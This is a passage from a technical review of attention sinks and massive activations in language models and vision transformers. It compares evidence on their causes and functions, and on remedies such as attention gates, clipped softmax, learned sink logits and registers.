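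*How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar path, in which a high-norm vector with a fixed direction at the first position directly triggers the sink. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' results for ordinary models, but it would be wrong as a general rule, because the models with DynamicTanh or extra normalisation formed sinks by other means.

### Copying a key is enough to create a sink

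Experiments on vision-language models show more directly that keys determine where attention goes. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) blocked attention to the original sink in four such models and copied the sink's key to another token, which then received much more attention. Copying the sink's value instead had almost no effect.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* controls for the norm of the key. In four models, giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key brought their share of attention within the image to between 91% and 97%, while a random key of the same norm brought it to at most 9%. Removing the sink direction from the keys of existing image sinks reduced their share to zero in three of the models. The fourth needed a slightly different edit because its image keys all shared an offset.

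The same paper tests how well different measurements identify sinks among the image tokens of seven models. It scores each measurement by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink has a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary token, which is 50% for guessing. A token's norm in the residual stream had an average AUC of 80.1%, but only 25.0% in the worst model, where sinks usually had lower norms than ordinary tokens. The similarity of a token's key to the text sink's key, after subtracting the average image key, had an AUC of at least 99% in every model.

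These edits show what happens inside an attention head. Normally, the model has to compute the key from the residual stream, but copying a key skips that step. A massive activation could therefore still be the usual source of a sink's key, as long as other sources are possible.

### How a sink could cause a high norm

A token's features may cause the attention it receives in a single pass through a network, but during training, that attention can also influence the features. Attention carries values forward from a sink to many tokens, and backpropagation, which computes how each parameter should change, sends a training signal back along the same connections.

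Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that this signal leads language models to develop massive activations. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at token $t$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \geq s} A_{ts}\, g_t$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token 90% of their attention, and all have the same gradient $g$, the first token's value receives a gradient of $900g$. In practice, gradients vary and partly cancel, but in several trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the first token's gradient at the input to attention was still typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

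A high norm can protect earlier layers from this concentration. Because RMSNorm divides a token by its length, it also divides the gradient that passes back through it. More precisely, the gain can't exceed

$$\frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the token's coordinates. Making a token 100 times as long lowers this limit to a hundredth. In the example, a signal of size 900 would shrink to about 9 relative to what an ordinary token would pass back. A large norm would therefore be useful in training even if attention could form the same sink without it.

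Chen and colleagues tested this by giving models another way to weaken the gradient. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by

$$\phi(\lVert v \rVert^2) = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}$$

where $C$ is a positive number learned for each head. The factor is close to zero for short vectors and close to 1 for long ones. Sink tokens usually have short values, so V-scale weakens their gradients most. It doesn't change the formula for attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys.

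The trained models had 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median concentration of gradients on the first token from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained, and became slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's norm in the residual stream clearly fell. The MLP's output for this token also shrank, although V-scale doesn't act on the MLP directly.

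V-scale also shrinks the values during the forward pass, which alone could have caused the result. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues trained another model of the same size that kept ordinary values in the forward pass and weakened the gradients only in backpropagation. Massive activations again became much smaller, while sinks largely remained. This is strong evidence that gradients on the value path contribute to high norms in these models.

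The two causal directions are therefore compatible. During training, a sink can create pressure for a large norm. In each forward pass of the finished model, the large norm can then appear before the sink and help produce the sink's key. This sequence fits the observation in *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* that sinks in a 30-billion-parameter model appeared first in deep layers and only later settled into a circuit that creates a high-norm first token within the first two layers.

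Chen and colleagues tested only Llama-style language models and say it is unclear whether the mechanism extends to multimodal transformers. But the first formula doesn't depend on causal masking. In a vision transformer, the sum would run over all tokens, so a patch that served as a sink would also collect gradients from the whole image. Training a vision transformer with V-scale would test this directly. If the norms of its high-norm patches fell while its sinks remained, gradients would be part of a shared cause.

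### Large values as a volume control

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that large values have another function, which is to rescale all the other values when combined with normalisation. In the example with four coordinates, a spike of 10 leaves the others at about 0.2 after RMSNorm, while a spike of 100 leaves them at 0.02, so the size of the spike does matter for this purpose.

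Their clearest evidence concerns outlier channels, which are large in most tokens. One of their models has an outlier channel at coordinate 304. The learned scale after normalisation is close to 1 for most coordinates, but as low as 0.004 for this one. During normalisation, the large value shrinks the other coordinates, and the scale then almost removes the large value. This happens before the keys are computed, so the large value can hardly be what attracts attention. Outlier channels and massive activations can therefore have different functions, although they sometimes share a coordinate.

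Preventing large values can make training fail. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and clipped values in the residual stream that exceeded a limit. With a limit of 100, training diverged. With a limit of 1,000, the final loss was 1.970, slightly higher than the 1.964 without clipping. When they added a learned gate to the output of attention, the model trained stably even with a limit of 10, reaching a loss of 1.960, compared with 1.957 for the gated model without clipping. The large values seem to have been needed mainly for attention, and a gate could serve most of the same function.

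Qiu and colleagues call this rescaling essential for training. That is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' model, which reached normal perplexity with a largest activation of only 92. One difference is that Qiu and colleagues clipped values that a standard architecture tends to produce, whereas Sun and colleagues changed the architecture so that such values did not develop.

They also disagree about DynamicTanh, which did not hurt perplexity in Sun and colleagues' experiments but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216 in Qiu and colleagues', or about 29% higher perplexity. Learning rates may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained the standard model at a rate of 0.0043, but DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both models. DynamicTanh may therefore be a good replacement for normalisation only at low learning rates, whereas normalisation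 also works at higher ones.

GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, offers further evidence that massive activations exist mainly to support attention sinks. Its attention heads include learned sinks that don't belong to any token. Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks or massive activations among its tokens, though its outlier channels remained. This fits both explanations of how sinks and norms are related, because without a sink token, the model doesn't need a massive activation to give a token a fixed key, and no token receives an unusually large share of the gradient.

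### Which causal orders survive?

| Proposed order | Language models | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Length itself attracts attention | Incompatible with normalisation before attention | Incompatible with normalisation before attention |
| A large added vector fixes the token's direction, which attracts attention | Supported in ordinary models, but not necessary for sinks | Supported in OpenCLIP-B and DINOv2-L |
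| An earlier feature leads to both the high norm and the sink | Supported in Llama-2, where the first attention layer marks the first token | Supported in DINOv2-B, where the feature is the position embedding |
| A sink leads to a high norm during training | Supported in models of up to 1 billion parameters | Untested |

The second and third orders can hold in the same network. In DINOv2-B, the position embeddings could select the corner patches, and the layer 8 MLP could then give those patches most of the direction that attracts attention. The blog post treats its evidence for a common cause as evidence that the high norm has no effect, but a common cause doesn't rule out such a chain.

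For vision transformers, the main gap is the lack of models trained to separate high norms from attention sinks. Nearly all the evidence comes from measuring or editing networks that were already trained. Training a large DINOv2 model with DynamicTanh in place of normalisation would closely match the language experiments. If the high-norm patches disappeared but the sinks remained, this would show that sinks can form without high norms in vision transformers, as they can in language models.

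## Do sink tokens suppress updates or carry global information?

Researchers have explained high-norm tokens in two ways. Darcet and colleagues proposed that models use redundant patches to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of the features inside CLIP, similarly describes outlier tokens as patches that encode the image as a whole rather than local detail. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argued instead that attention heads use such patches to do nothing. These explanations are hard to combine because other tokens would receive information from the high-norm token under the first but almost nothing under the second.

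The usual explanations of sinks in language models are closer to the second account. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, group them by whether sinks supply a bias that attention layers lack, switch off heads that a text doesn't need, or prevent over-mixing. None of these explanations requires the sink to store information about the text.

### The evidence for doing nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues looked for the source of the very large activations that make transformers hard to quantise. In two late layers of BERT, over 97% of the activations more than six standard deviations from the mean were at full stops, commas and the separator that BERT places after a text. One head gave almost all its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small, so it added little more than noise. On other texts, the same head gave part of its attention to ordinary words and updated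 only some positions.

Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small vision transformer (22 million parameters) trained on ImageNet. Its outliers were mostly on uninformative patches, and a head in the next layer gave those patches most of its attention. Their value vectors were clearly shorter than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to bring them closer to zero. But the remaining value could also be useful as a small constant update, and its length alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

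Their explanation also covers why the activations grow so large. A softmax weight reaches exactly zero only if another logit is infinitely higher, so widening the gap always brings a head that should add nothing slightly closer to doing so. Layer normalisation shrinks large inputs, so the MLP before it has to produce an enormous output to widen the gap. Training therefore keeps increasing the outliers. This pressure should weaken with time, though, because once an outlier dominates a vector, increasing it further barely changes the normalised result.

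### How to tell a no-op sink from a broadcast sink

Fesser and colleagues proposed measurements that separate the two accounts. If $s$ is the sink, the head's output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = A_{is} v_s + \sum_{j \neq s} A_{ij} v_j$$

For tokens that attend mostly to $s$, a no-op sink makes $o_i$ negligible, while with a broadcast sink the term $A_{is}v_s$ dominates.

A head could produce a negligible output in two ways. The sink's value could be close to zero, or it could cancel the contributions of the other tokens. Fesser and colleagues show that cancellation becomes impossible as the sink gets stronger. Suppose every token gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, no other value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens can then contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, which gives

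$$(1-\epsilon)\,\lVert v_s \rVert \leq \delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$$

If $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the value vector of a sink that receives 90% of the attention can have a norm of at most $0.11/0.9$, or about 0.12. At 99%, the limit is $0.02/0.99$, about 0.02. A no-op sink that receives nearly all the attention must therefore have a very short value vector.

A broadcast sink is recognisable by the pattern of its updates. If three tokens give it 90%, 95% and 99% of their attention, they receive roughly $0.90v_s$, $0.95v_s$ and $0.99v_s$. These are multiples of one vector, so the matrix $U$ that contains all the updates has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues measure this by the stable rank,

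$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U \rVert_F^2}{\lVert U \rVert_2^2}$$

where the numerator is the sum of all squared entries and the denominator is the square of the largest singular value. The stable rank is 1 if all updates point along the same line, and $n$ if $n$ equally long updates are at right angles to each other.

A rank of one means that the tokens receive the same vector, but that vector may not contain any information about the image. A vector that was identical for every image would also give a rank of one. "Broadcast" could therefore refer to either adding a constant or distributing image content.

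A useful no-op sink must also draw attention only from tokens that need no update. Fesser and colleagues show that a head can achieve this through a strong query-key interaction in one direction or through a sink vector with a very large norm, and they suggest that the large norm may explain massive activations. Their derivation leaves out normalisation, so in a real transformer a large norm could work only by fixing the sink's direction.

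### Two artificial tasks with known solutions

To check the measurements, Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, each of which requires a different kind of sink. Both tasks use sequences of 32 tokens with 64 coordinates each.

In the no-op task, a single head should add nothing to some tokens and make a large update to the rest. The first position is a dedicated token that doesn't count towards the error. The trained head used this position as a sink, giving it 99.29% of its attention when it should add nothing and 1.22% otherwise. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, while ordinary value vectors averaged 7.872. Setting the sink's value vector to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.500. Blocking attention to the sink raised the error to 0.144.

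The task gives the head an empty position, much like a register. The result shows that a head will use such a position if it has one, but not that it would repurpose an image patch if it didn't. In a related version, sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens needed no update. They also formed when the correct update was weaker than usual but not zero.

The broadcast task requires communication. A two-layer model must find the token $x_{j^*}$ that lies furthest along a fixed direction and add a transformed copy of it to every token:

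$$y_i = x_i + x_{j^*}R$$

where $R$ is a fixed matrix that approximately preserves lengths. The model gave the right token about 93% of its attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. Fesser and colleagues then replaced that token's value in the second layer with the corresponding value from another sequence. The output moved towards the other sequence's answer, and its error against that answer fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Inserting an ordinary value from the other sequence gave an error of 2.123, so the improvement depended on the specific content.

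The same swap in the first layer transferred almost nothing, with an error of 1.868 against the other sequence's answer. Yet setting the value there to zero did more damage than in the second layer, raising the error on the original task from 0.048 to 4.365. Zeroing can therefore cause a large loss even where a swap transfers almost none of the content.

### Both kinds of sink in trained vision models

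Fesser and colleagues then examined pretrained vision transformers, including OpenAI's large CLIP model, the giant version of DINOv2 and EVA Giant. In CLIP and EVA, [CLS] is the main sink in the early layers, while patches are the main sinks in deeper layers. This shift is more pronounced in EVA. Sinks with small-norm value vectors occur mainly in earlier layers and broadcast sinks mainly in deeper ones, and particular heads specialise in using sinks.

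In DINOv2-giant with four registers, both kinds of sink reappear among the registers, but most register sinks have short value vectors, so attending to them adds almost nothing. This is striking because Darcet and colleagues introduced registers as places to store information.

Fesser and colleagues intervened on sink values in pretrained models and measured the change in the final patch representations:

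| Change to the sink | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to it | Large effect | Large effect |

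The first row confirms that the two kinds work differently. The second and third qualify the memory account, because in the tested heads the sink mostly adds a vector that is nearly the same for every image. If a broadcast sink distributed information about a particular image, it should pass on the wrong information after a swap, as it did in the artificial task. The nearly constant vector agrees with the earlier finding that registers can be replaced by their averages without hurting classification.

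The swaps don't rule out a smaller image-specific contribution. Substituting an ordinary value is a severe disturbance, so a "much smaller" effect can still matter for some tasks. The swaps also keep the original image's attention weights, and even a constant value can help encode the image if the head adds it more strongly to some patches than to others.

### Why probes still find the image's class

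Linear probes can often identify an image's class from a high-norm token. This is compatible with the swap results if the class information makes up only a small part of what the head adds. Suppose a sink's value is (10, 0.5) in pictures of dogs and (10, −0.5) in pictures of cats. A probe can always tell the two apart from the second number alone. But swapping the values changes the update by a length of only 1, about a tenth of its total length, whereas substituting an equally long value at right angles would change it by about 14.

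A head also multiplies the normalised vector by its value matrix $W_V$, which can remove some directions entirely. This may happen in OpenCLIP, if Darcet and colleagues are right that its outliers lie in the null space of the value projection. They inferred this from how maps of the values looked, and left the explanation to later work.

This observation suggests how one high-norm token could serve as both kinds of sink. Write its normalised vector as $cu + r$, where $u$ is the direction of the massive activations and $r$ is everything else. Its value is then

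$$v_s = c\,W_V u + W_V r$$

Normalisation has already made $r$ small. If a head's $W_V$ maps $u$ to zero, only the small second term remains, so the token is a no-op sink. Otherwise, the first term dominates, and the token adds nearly the same vector in every image. Measuring $\lVert W_V u \rVert$ for each head would test this explanation.

There is at least one way around this limit. Lappe and Giese found that in DINOv2-giant with registers, the layer normalisation before the last attention step shrinks the massive channels. This makes the last attention layer a good place to look for a sink that distributes information about the image.

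Some studies report more direct support for one side or the other, but each leaves a gap:

- **Zeroed sinks in CLIP.** *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* calls CLIP's patch sinks attention dumps, because zeroing them hardly changed accuracy, although [CLS] gives them 56.5 times as much attention as regular patches in the last layer. The result fits a no-op sink, although Jiang and colleagues found a large loss in OpenCLIP-B when they switched off the neurons that create high norms. Zeroing a few tokens may leave other sinks in place, while switching off the neurons affects every high-norm token.
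- **Suppressed sinks in image generators.** *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* suppressed the most attended tokens at every step of generation and found no drop in standard measures. This is evidence against treating high attention as a sign of importance, but it doesn't show whether these sinks add nothing or add something redundant.
- **Coarse image structure.** *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* found a moderate correlation between the features of test-time registers and the amount of coarse, slowly varying structure in an image. Adding tokens built from these features to an image generator improved its FID, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 20.5 to 20.1. Another system can therefore make some use of the information, but this doesn't show that the original model does.

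In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing both what the tokens contain and whether the model uses it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few learned features, on layer 8 of the small DINOv2 models. Features from registers seemed to represent high-level concepts, while those from high-norm patches seemed to represent mostly background and texture. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17%, while removing those from high-norm patches lowered it by 0.31%.

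But removing the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05%, almost as much, so the effect can't depend mainly on what the features represent. Varma and colleagues attribute it to a general stabilising function of the registers. The autoencoders may also contribute. Those trained only on registers or outliers reproduced those tokens' activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.63, so replacing a register with its reconstruction could be disruptive even before any feature is removed.

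The figure for high-norm patches is also weak evidence about true outliers, because Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of patches by norm at a model size where Darcet and colleagues had found no separate high-norm group.

### What happens when a model has other ways to do both jobs

If sinks serve two purposes, giving a model another way to achieve one of them should mainly affect the sinks that serve that purpose. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training ViT-L models on ImageNet with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. They tried two additions to the standard architecture.

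The first is a gate, which multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1. The token being updated determines these numbers, so the model can suppress an update without sending attention to a sink. The second is a global pathway, which averages information from all tokens and returns it to each of them:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_G x_j, \qquad x'_i = x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_O\, g$$

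The softmax weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, each token has its own $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1, and $o_i$ is now the complete attention update. The pathway has no position in the sequence, so no token can attend to it.

Even when given the pathway, the model kept using its attention sink on the artificial broadcast task, and the sink received up to 91% of the attention in the second layer. Fesser and colleagues therefore penalised the part of the attention update common to all tokens. This reduced the highest share of attention to 6% with little change in the error. They used the same penalty in the image models.

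| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K mIoU | VOC 2012 mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7 | 61.0 |

For these counts, a head has a sink if at least 90% of tokens give the same token at least half their attention. The sink is a no-op sink if its value vector is at most a fifth as long as the average of the others, and a broadcast sink if it is at least half as long.

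The gate removed the few no-op sinks but greatly increased the number of broadcast sinks. Fesser and colleagues conclude that giving the model an explicit way to suppress updates moved shared computation towards broadcast sinks. The penalised pathway then removed most of the added broadcast sinks. The model with the fewest sinks did worst on all three tests, so the number of sinks is a poor measure of a model's quality.

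The increase may also come from the counting rule, which uses the length of the sink's value before the gate acts. A head with a gate doesn't need a short value to do nothing, because it can attend to a sink with a long value and then close the gate. The rule would count this as a broadcast sink even though the tokens received almost no update. Measuring the output after the gate would show how many of the 3.80 sinks actually broadcast anything.

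Fesser and colleagues report most of the experiment's other limits themselves. They trained each model only once. The two models with a pathway also started with a much larger scale on their attention and MLP outputs, so the fall from 3.80 to 0.53 may not come entirely from the pathway and penalty. If a sink must receive at least half the attention of every token, rather than of 90% of tokens, the standard model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate has almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still increase under this stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56.

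Sinks were also rare in the standard model, with 0.25 no-op sinks per image across the 368 heads counted (16 in each of 23 layers), or fewer than one per 1,000 heads. A model such as DINOv2-giant, with a distinct group of high-norm patches, might respond differently.

A separate experiment compared gates with registers, using three training runs for each design. On ADE20K, the score rose from 16.6 to 18.7 with registers, 18.6 with a gate and 20.0 with both. On VOC 2012, it rose from 43.8 to 49.9 with registers, 48.0 with a gate and 52.2 with both. ImageNet accuracy stayed close to 69% throughout. Using both raised the ADE20K and VOC 2012 scores more than either alone, but by less than the sum of their separate gains. Some added gain is expected if registers and gates address different problems, but it could also occur if each only partly solved the same problem.

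### Which of these roles occur in language models?

It is well established that attention heads in language models use sinks to suppress updates. BERT's delimiter heads and Gemma 7B's apostrophe head both do this, and in the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, a zero-value bias could replace the sink token.

There is less evidence that sinks add a constant vector. Llama-2 works normally when its massive activations are replaced by their averages, but it would also do so if the sink were a no-op, because the averages preserve the sink's key as well as its value. In Gu and colleagues' models, allowing the bias to learn a value did not lower the loss. Zhang, Khan and Papyan propose a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". Judging by the name, tokens carry away a mark from the sink, which would mean that the sink broadcasts information.

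A first-token sink can't store information about the whole text because the causal mask prevents it from receiving anything from later tokens. If every text begins with the same marker, the sink's vector is also the same every time. Sinks at later full stops or line breaks could contain information about the text before them. In a vision transformer, any patch can collect information from the whole image. The memory role that Darcet and colleagues proposed is therefore possible for sinks in vision models but not for the most common sink in language models.

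Fesser and colleagues applied their tests only to vision transformers. The closest equivalent in a language model would be to measure value lengths and swap values at the delimiter sinks of Llama-2-7B. If the swaps also had little effect there, the sinks in both kinds of model would mostly add nothing or a constant, even where the architecture allows them to do more.

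## Do remedies for one kind of model work in the other?

If high-norm patches and attention sinks in language models have the same cause, a change that removes it should work in both kinds of model. A well-tuned remedy that works in only one is evidence against a shared cause. Success in both is weaker evidence for one, because a general remedy can work on several causes. For example, if a remedy has a 90% chance of working in both kinds of model when they share a cause and an 80% chance when they don't, success raises the odds of a shared cause by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the chance without a shared cause were 30%, the factor would be 3.

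An extra token is a very general remedy. A change whose only effect is to let attention heads add nothing is more specific, so its results are more informative.

### Exact zeros and gates

Bondarenko and colleagues designed two such changes after concluding that heads use sinks to avoid updating a token. Clipped softmax stretches the usual attention weights and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

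$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta \geq 1,\; \gamma \leq 0$$

Only $\gamma$ mattered, so they set $\zeta$ to 1. With $\gamma = -0.025$, their best setting for BERT, a weight $w$ becomes $1.025w - 0.025$, and every weight below about 0.024 becomes zero. A head can then ignore a token completely without an infinite gap between logits. Clipped weights also pass no gradient back, so training stops widening the gap.

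The other change is a gate on each head's output:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x)) \odot \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V$$

Here $G$ is a small learned function that gives one number per head for the token being updated. If the sigmoid returns 0.01, the head's update shrinks to 1% of its size, regardless of which tokens the head attends to.

Bondarenko and colleagues trained three kinds of model from scratch: BERT, a 125-million-parameter version of the causal language model OPT, and the small vision transformer ViT-S/16. They then converted the weights and activations to 8-bit numbers, which works badly when a few activations are huge. The table gives the largest value in the attention layers' outputs, averaged over the test data. Scores are perplexity for BERT and OPT, and ImageNet accuracy for ViT-S/16.

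| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Score | Score at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, with extra weight decay | Standard | 87.7 | 15.96 | 39.46 |
| | Clipped | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.22 |
| | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| ViT-S/16 | Standard | 358.5 | 80.75% | 69.24% |
| | Clipped | 69.3 | 80.24% | 78.71% |
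| | Gated | 86.0 | 80.62% | 79.16% |
| ViT-S/16, with extra normalisation | Standard | 81.1 | 80.98% | 79.62% |
| | Clipped | 73.7 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 79.8 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

Both remedies worked very well in BERT. For the other two models, the paper's main results combine the remedies with a second change and so overstate their effect. In OPT, that change was weight decay on the learned scales of layer normalisation, which by itself lowered the largest activation from 340 to 87.7. Gating also had an effect of its own, lowering the largest activation to about 36 without the extra weight decay.

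In the vision transformer, the second change was to add layer normalisation directly after the patch embedding, where Bondarenko and colleagues had noticed outliers already appearing. This reduced the largest activation from 358.5 to 81.1, and neither remedy then made much further difference. The clipped model in the main results also used $\gamma = -0.0001$, which sets only attention weights below about 0.0001 to zero. With 196 patches and a [CLS] token, the average weight is 0.005, about fifty times that threshold, so this model's attention was almost ordinary softmax.

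Without the extra normalisation, clipping and gating each cut the largest activation to about a quarter of its size or less, which is evidence that the outliers in ViT-S/16 are related to attention. But normalising the patch embeddings worked about as well, even though it doesn't give heads a new way to add nothing. The network may have been using its patch embeddings to mark sink patches. Normalisation would then shrink the outliers by blocking the marking, while clipping and gating would shrink them by removing the need for it. This doesn't explain why the normalised model didn't build large outliers in a later layer, as BERT and OPT do.

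### Different responses to clipping

The strength of clipping that worked best also differed between BERT and the vision transformer. Bondarenko and colleagues wrote $\gamma = -\alpha/T$ for sequences of $T$ tokens and tested several values of $\alpha$ in a six-layer BERT. Values from 2 to 4 greatly reduced outliers at all lengths from 32 to 256 tokens without harming perplexity. A short calculation suggests why. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of $1/T$, which clipping turns into

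$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{T}\right)$$

before the cut at zero. This is negative once $\alpha$ is slightly above 1. With $\alpha$ between 2 and 4, a head can therefore add exactly nothing by attending to everything equally, and it needs no sink.

In a shorter training run of the vision transformer, without the extra normalisation, $\gamma = -0.003$ lowered the largest activation from 426 to 99. That $\gamma$ corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.6, which is too low for evenly spread attention to vanish. With $\gamma = -0.01$, $\alpha$ is about 2, which is high enough, but the largest activation was 391. If these heads had needed only a way to add nothing, the second setting should have worked at least as well as the first. Clipping may have disrupted training in some other way, since accuracy fell slightly, but this result counts against assuming that the two models work in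 the same way.

The failure of clipping in OPT is easier to reconcile with a shared cause. Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain it, but the causal mask, which limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens, may explain it. Their strongest setting for OPT, $\gamma = -12/512$, turns evenly spread attention into zero only if a token can attend to at least 44 tokens, so the first 43 tokens in each text would still need a sink. BERT and the vision transformer don't have this problem because every token can attend to the whole sequence. *Softpick* (2025) reports language models without sinks or massive activations after replacing softmax with a rectified version, so OPT's result need not apply to every method that allows attention weights of zero.

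### Which property of a gate removes sinks?

Bondarenko and colleagues mostly measured activations, and the language models on which they tested gates had at most 1.3 billion parameters. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues also measured attention to the first token. They compared gates in a 15-billion-parameter language model that uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 400 billion tokens.

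| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each coordinate of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value for a head's whole output | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
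| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row is a control. It adds the same kind of computation but can at most halve an update, and it left the sink almost unchanged. The gates that removed the sink could close almost completely, and did so for individual heads and tokens. In the best model, the average gate value was 0.116. This is strong evidence that sinks in these models exist mainly to suppress updates.

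Perplexity is less reliable evidence of the cause, because it also improved with the gate that couldn't close. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output projections, which are both linear. A gate could therefore improve a vision model's performance on its task even if the model had no sinks to remove.

The gate on the value vectors cut massive activations by almost 90%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues say this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, although their own figures show a drop of more than a third. The result still makes sense if the sink suppresses updates. A gate on values can make the first token's value small without a massive activation, but the gate depends on the token that supplies the value, not on the one receiving the update. Heads that need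 to skip an update for only some tokens therefore still need a sink.

The evidence for gates is more mixed in vision transformers. Gates reduced large activations in ViT-S/16. In Fesser and colleagues' ViT-L, they removed the few no-op sinks, but broadcast sinks became more common. Gates seem to address the same need in both kinds of model, but that need may account for fewer of the sinks in vision transformers. Repeating the control in a large DINOv2 model, with the gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1, would show whether closing the gate matters there too.

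### The sink logit in gpt-oss

OpenAI built a simpler remedy into its gpt-oss models. Each head has a learned number $s$ that competes with the ordinary logits $\ell_{ij}$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_k e^{\ell_{ik}}}$$

According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model discards the share of attention that goes to $s$ and doesn't rescale the rest. If five tokens have logits of 0 and $s = 6$, the tokens together receive $5/408$ of the attention, or about 1.2%. *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another released language model with the same design. Setting $s$ to 0 gives the modified softmax that Xiao and colleagues tested. Ordinary tokens still acted as sinks with that softmax.

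Reports disagree about whether the learned version works better. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found no attention sinks or massive activations among the tokens of gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found first-token sinks in the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, especially in its middle layers. The strength of these sinks rose and fell from layer to layer, probably because gpt-oss alternates between layers with full attention and layers in which each token can attend only to nearby tokens. Differences in the layers examined or in the cut-off for counting a token as a sink could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not the different findings about massive activations.

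*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proposes that the first token remains useful because the sink logit $s$ has no value vector, so it can't add a constant to the update. This doesn't fit Gu and colleagues' small language models, where a bias with a value of zero completely replaced the first-token sink. That bias had a learned key, so its logit varied with the query. In gpt-oss, $s$ is the same for every token, so a head can skip an update only by lowering all the other logits relative to $s$. This could be harder to learn, and the gate that was the same for every input also left most of the sink in place. Giving gpt-oss-style models a sink logit that depends on the query, but still has no value vector, would distinguish the two explanations.

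Training a vision transformer with such a logit would also be informative, because the logit can't store image content or add a constant to the attention output. The closest experiment in a large vision model used an attention bias, which has both a key and a value.

### Registers against biases in DINOv3

*DINOv3* tests remedies from both fields on its 7-billion-parameter model. An appendix compares four versions after 150,000 training steps and reports one score for each. The full training run was 1 million steps.

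| Remedy | High-norm patches | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| Four registers | Gone | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Attention bias | Fewer, but some remain | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| "Value gating" | No clear outliers, but higher norms overall | 86.3 | 52.2 |

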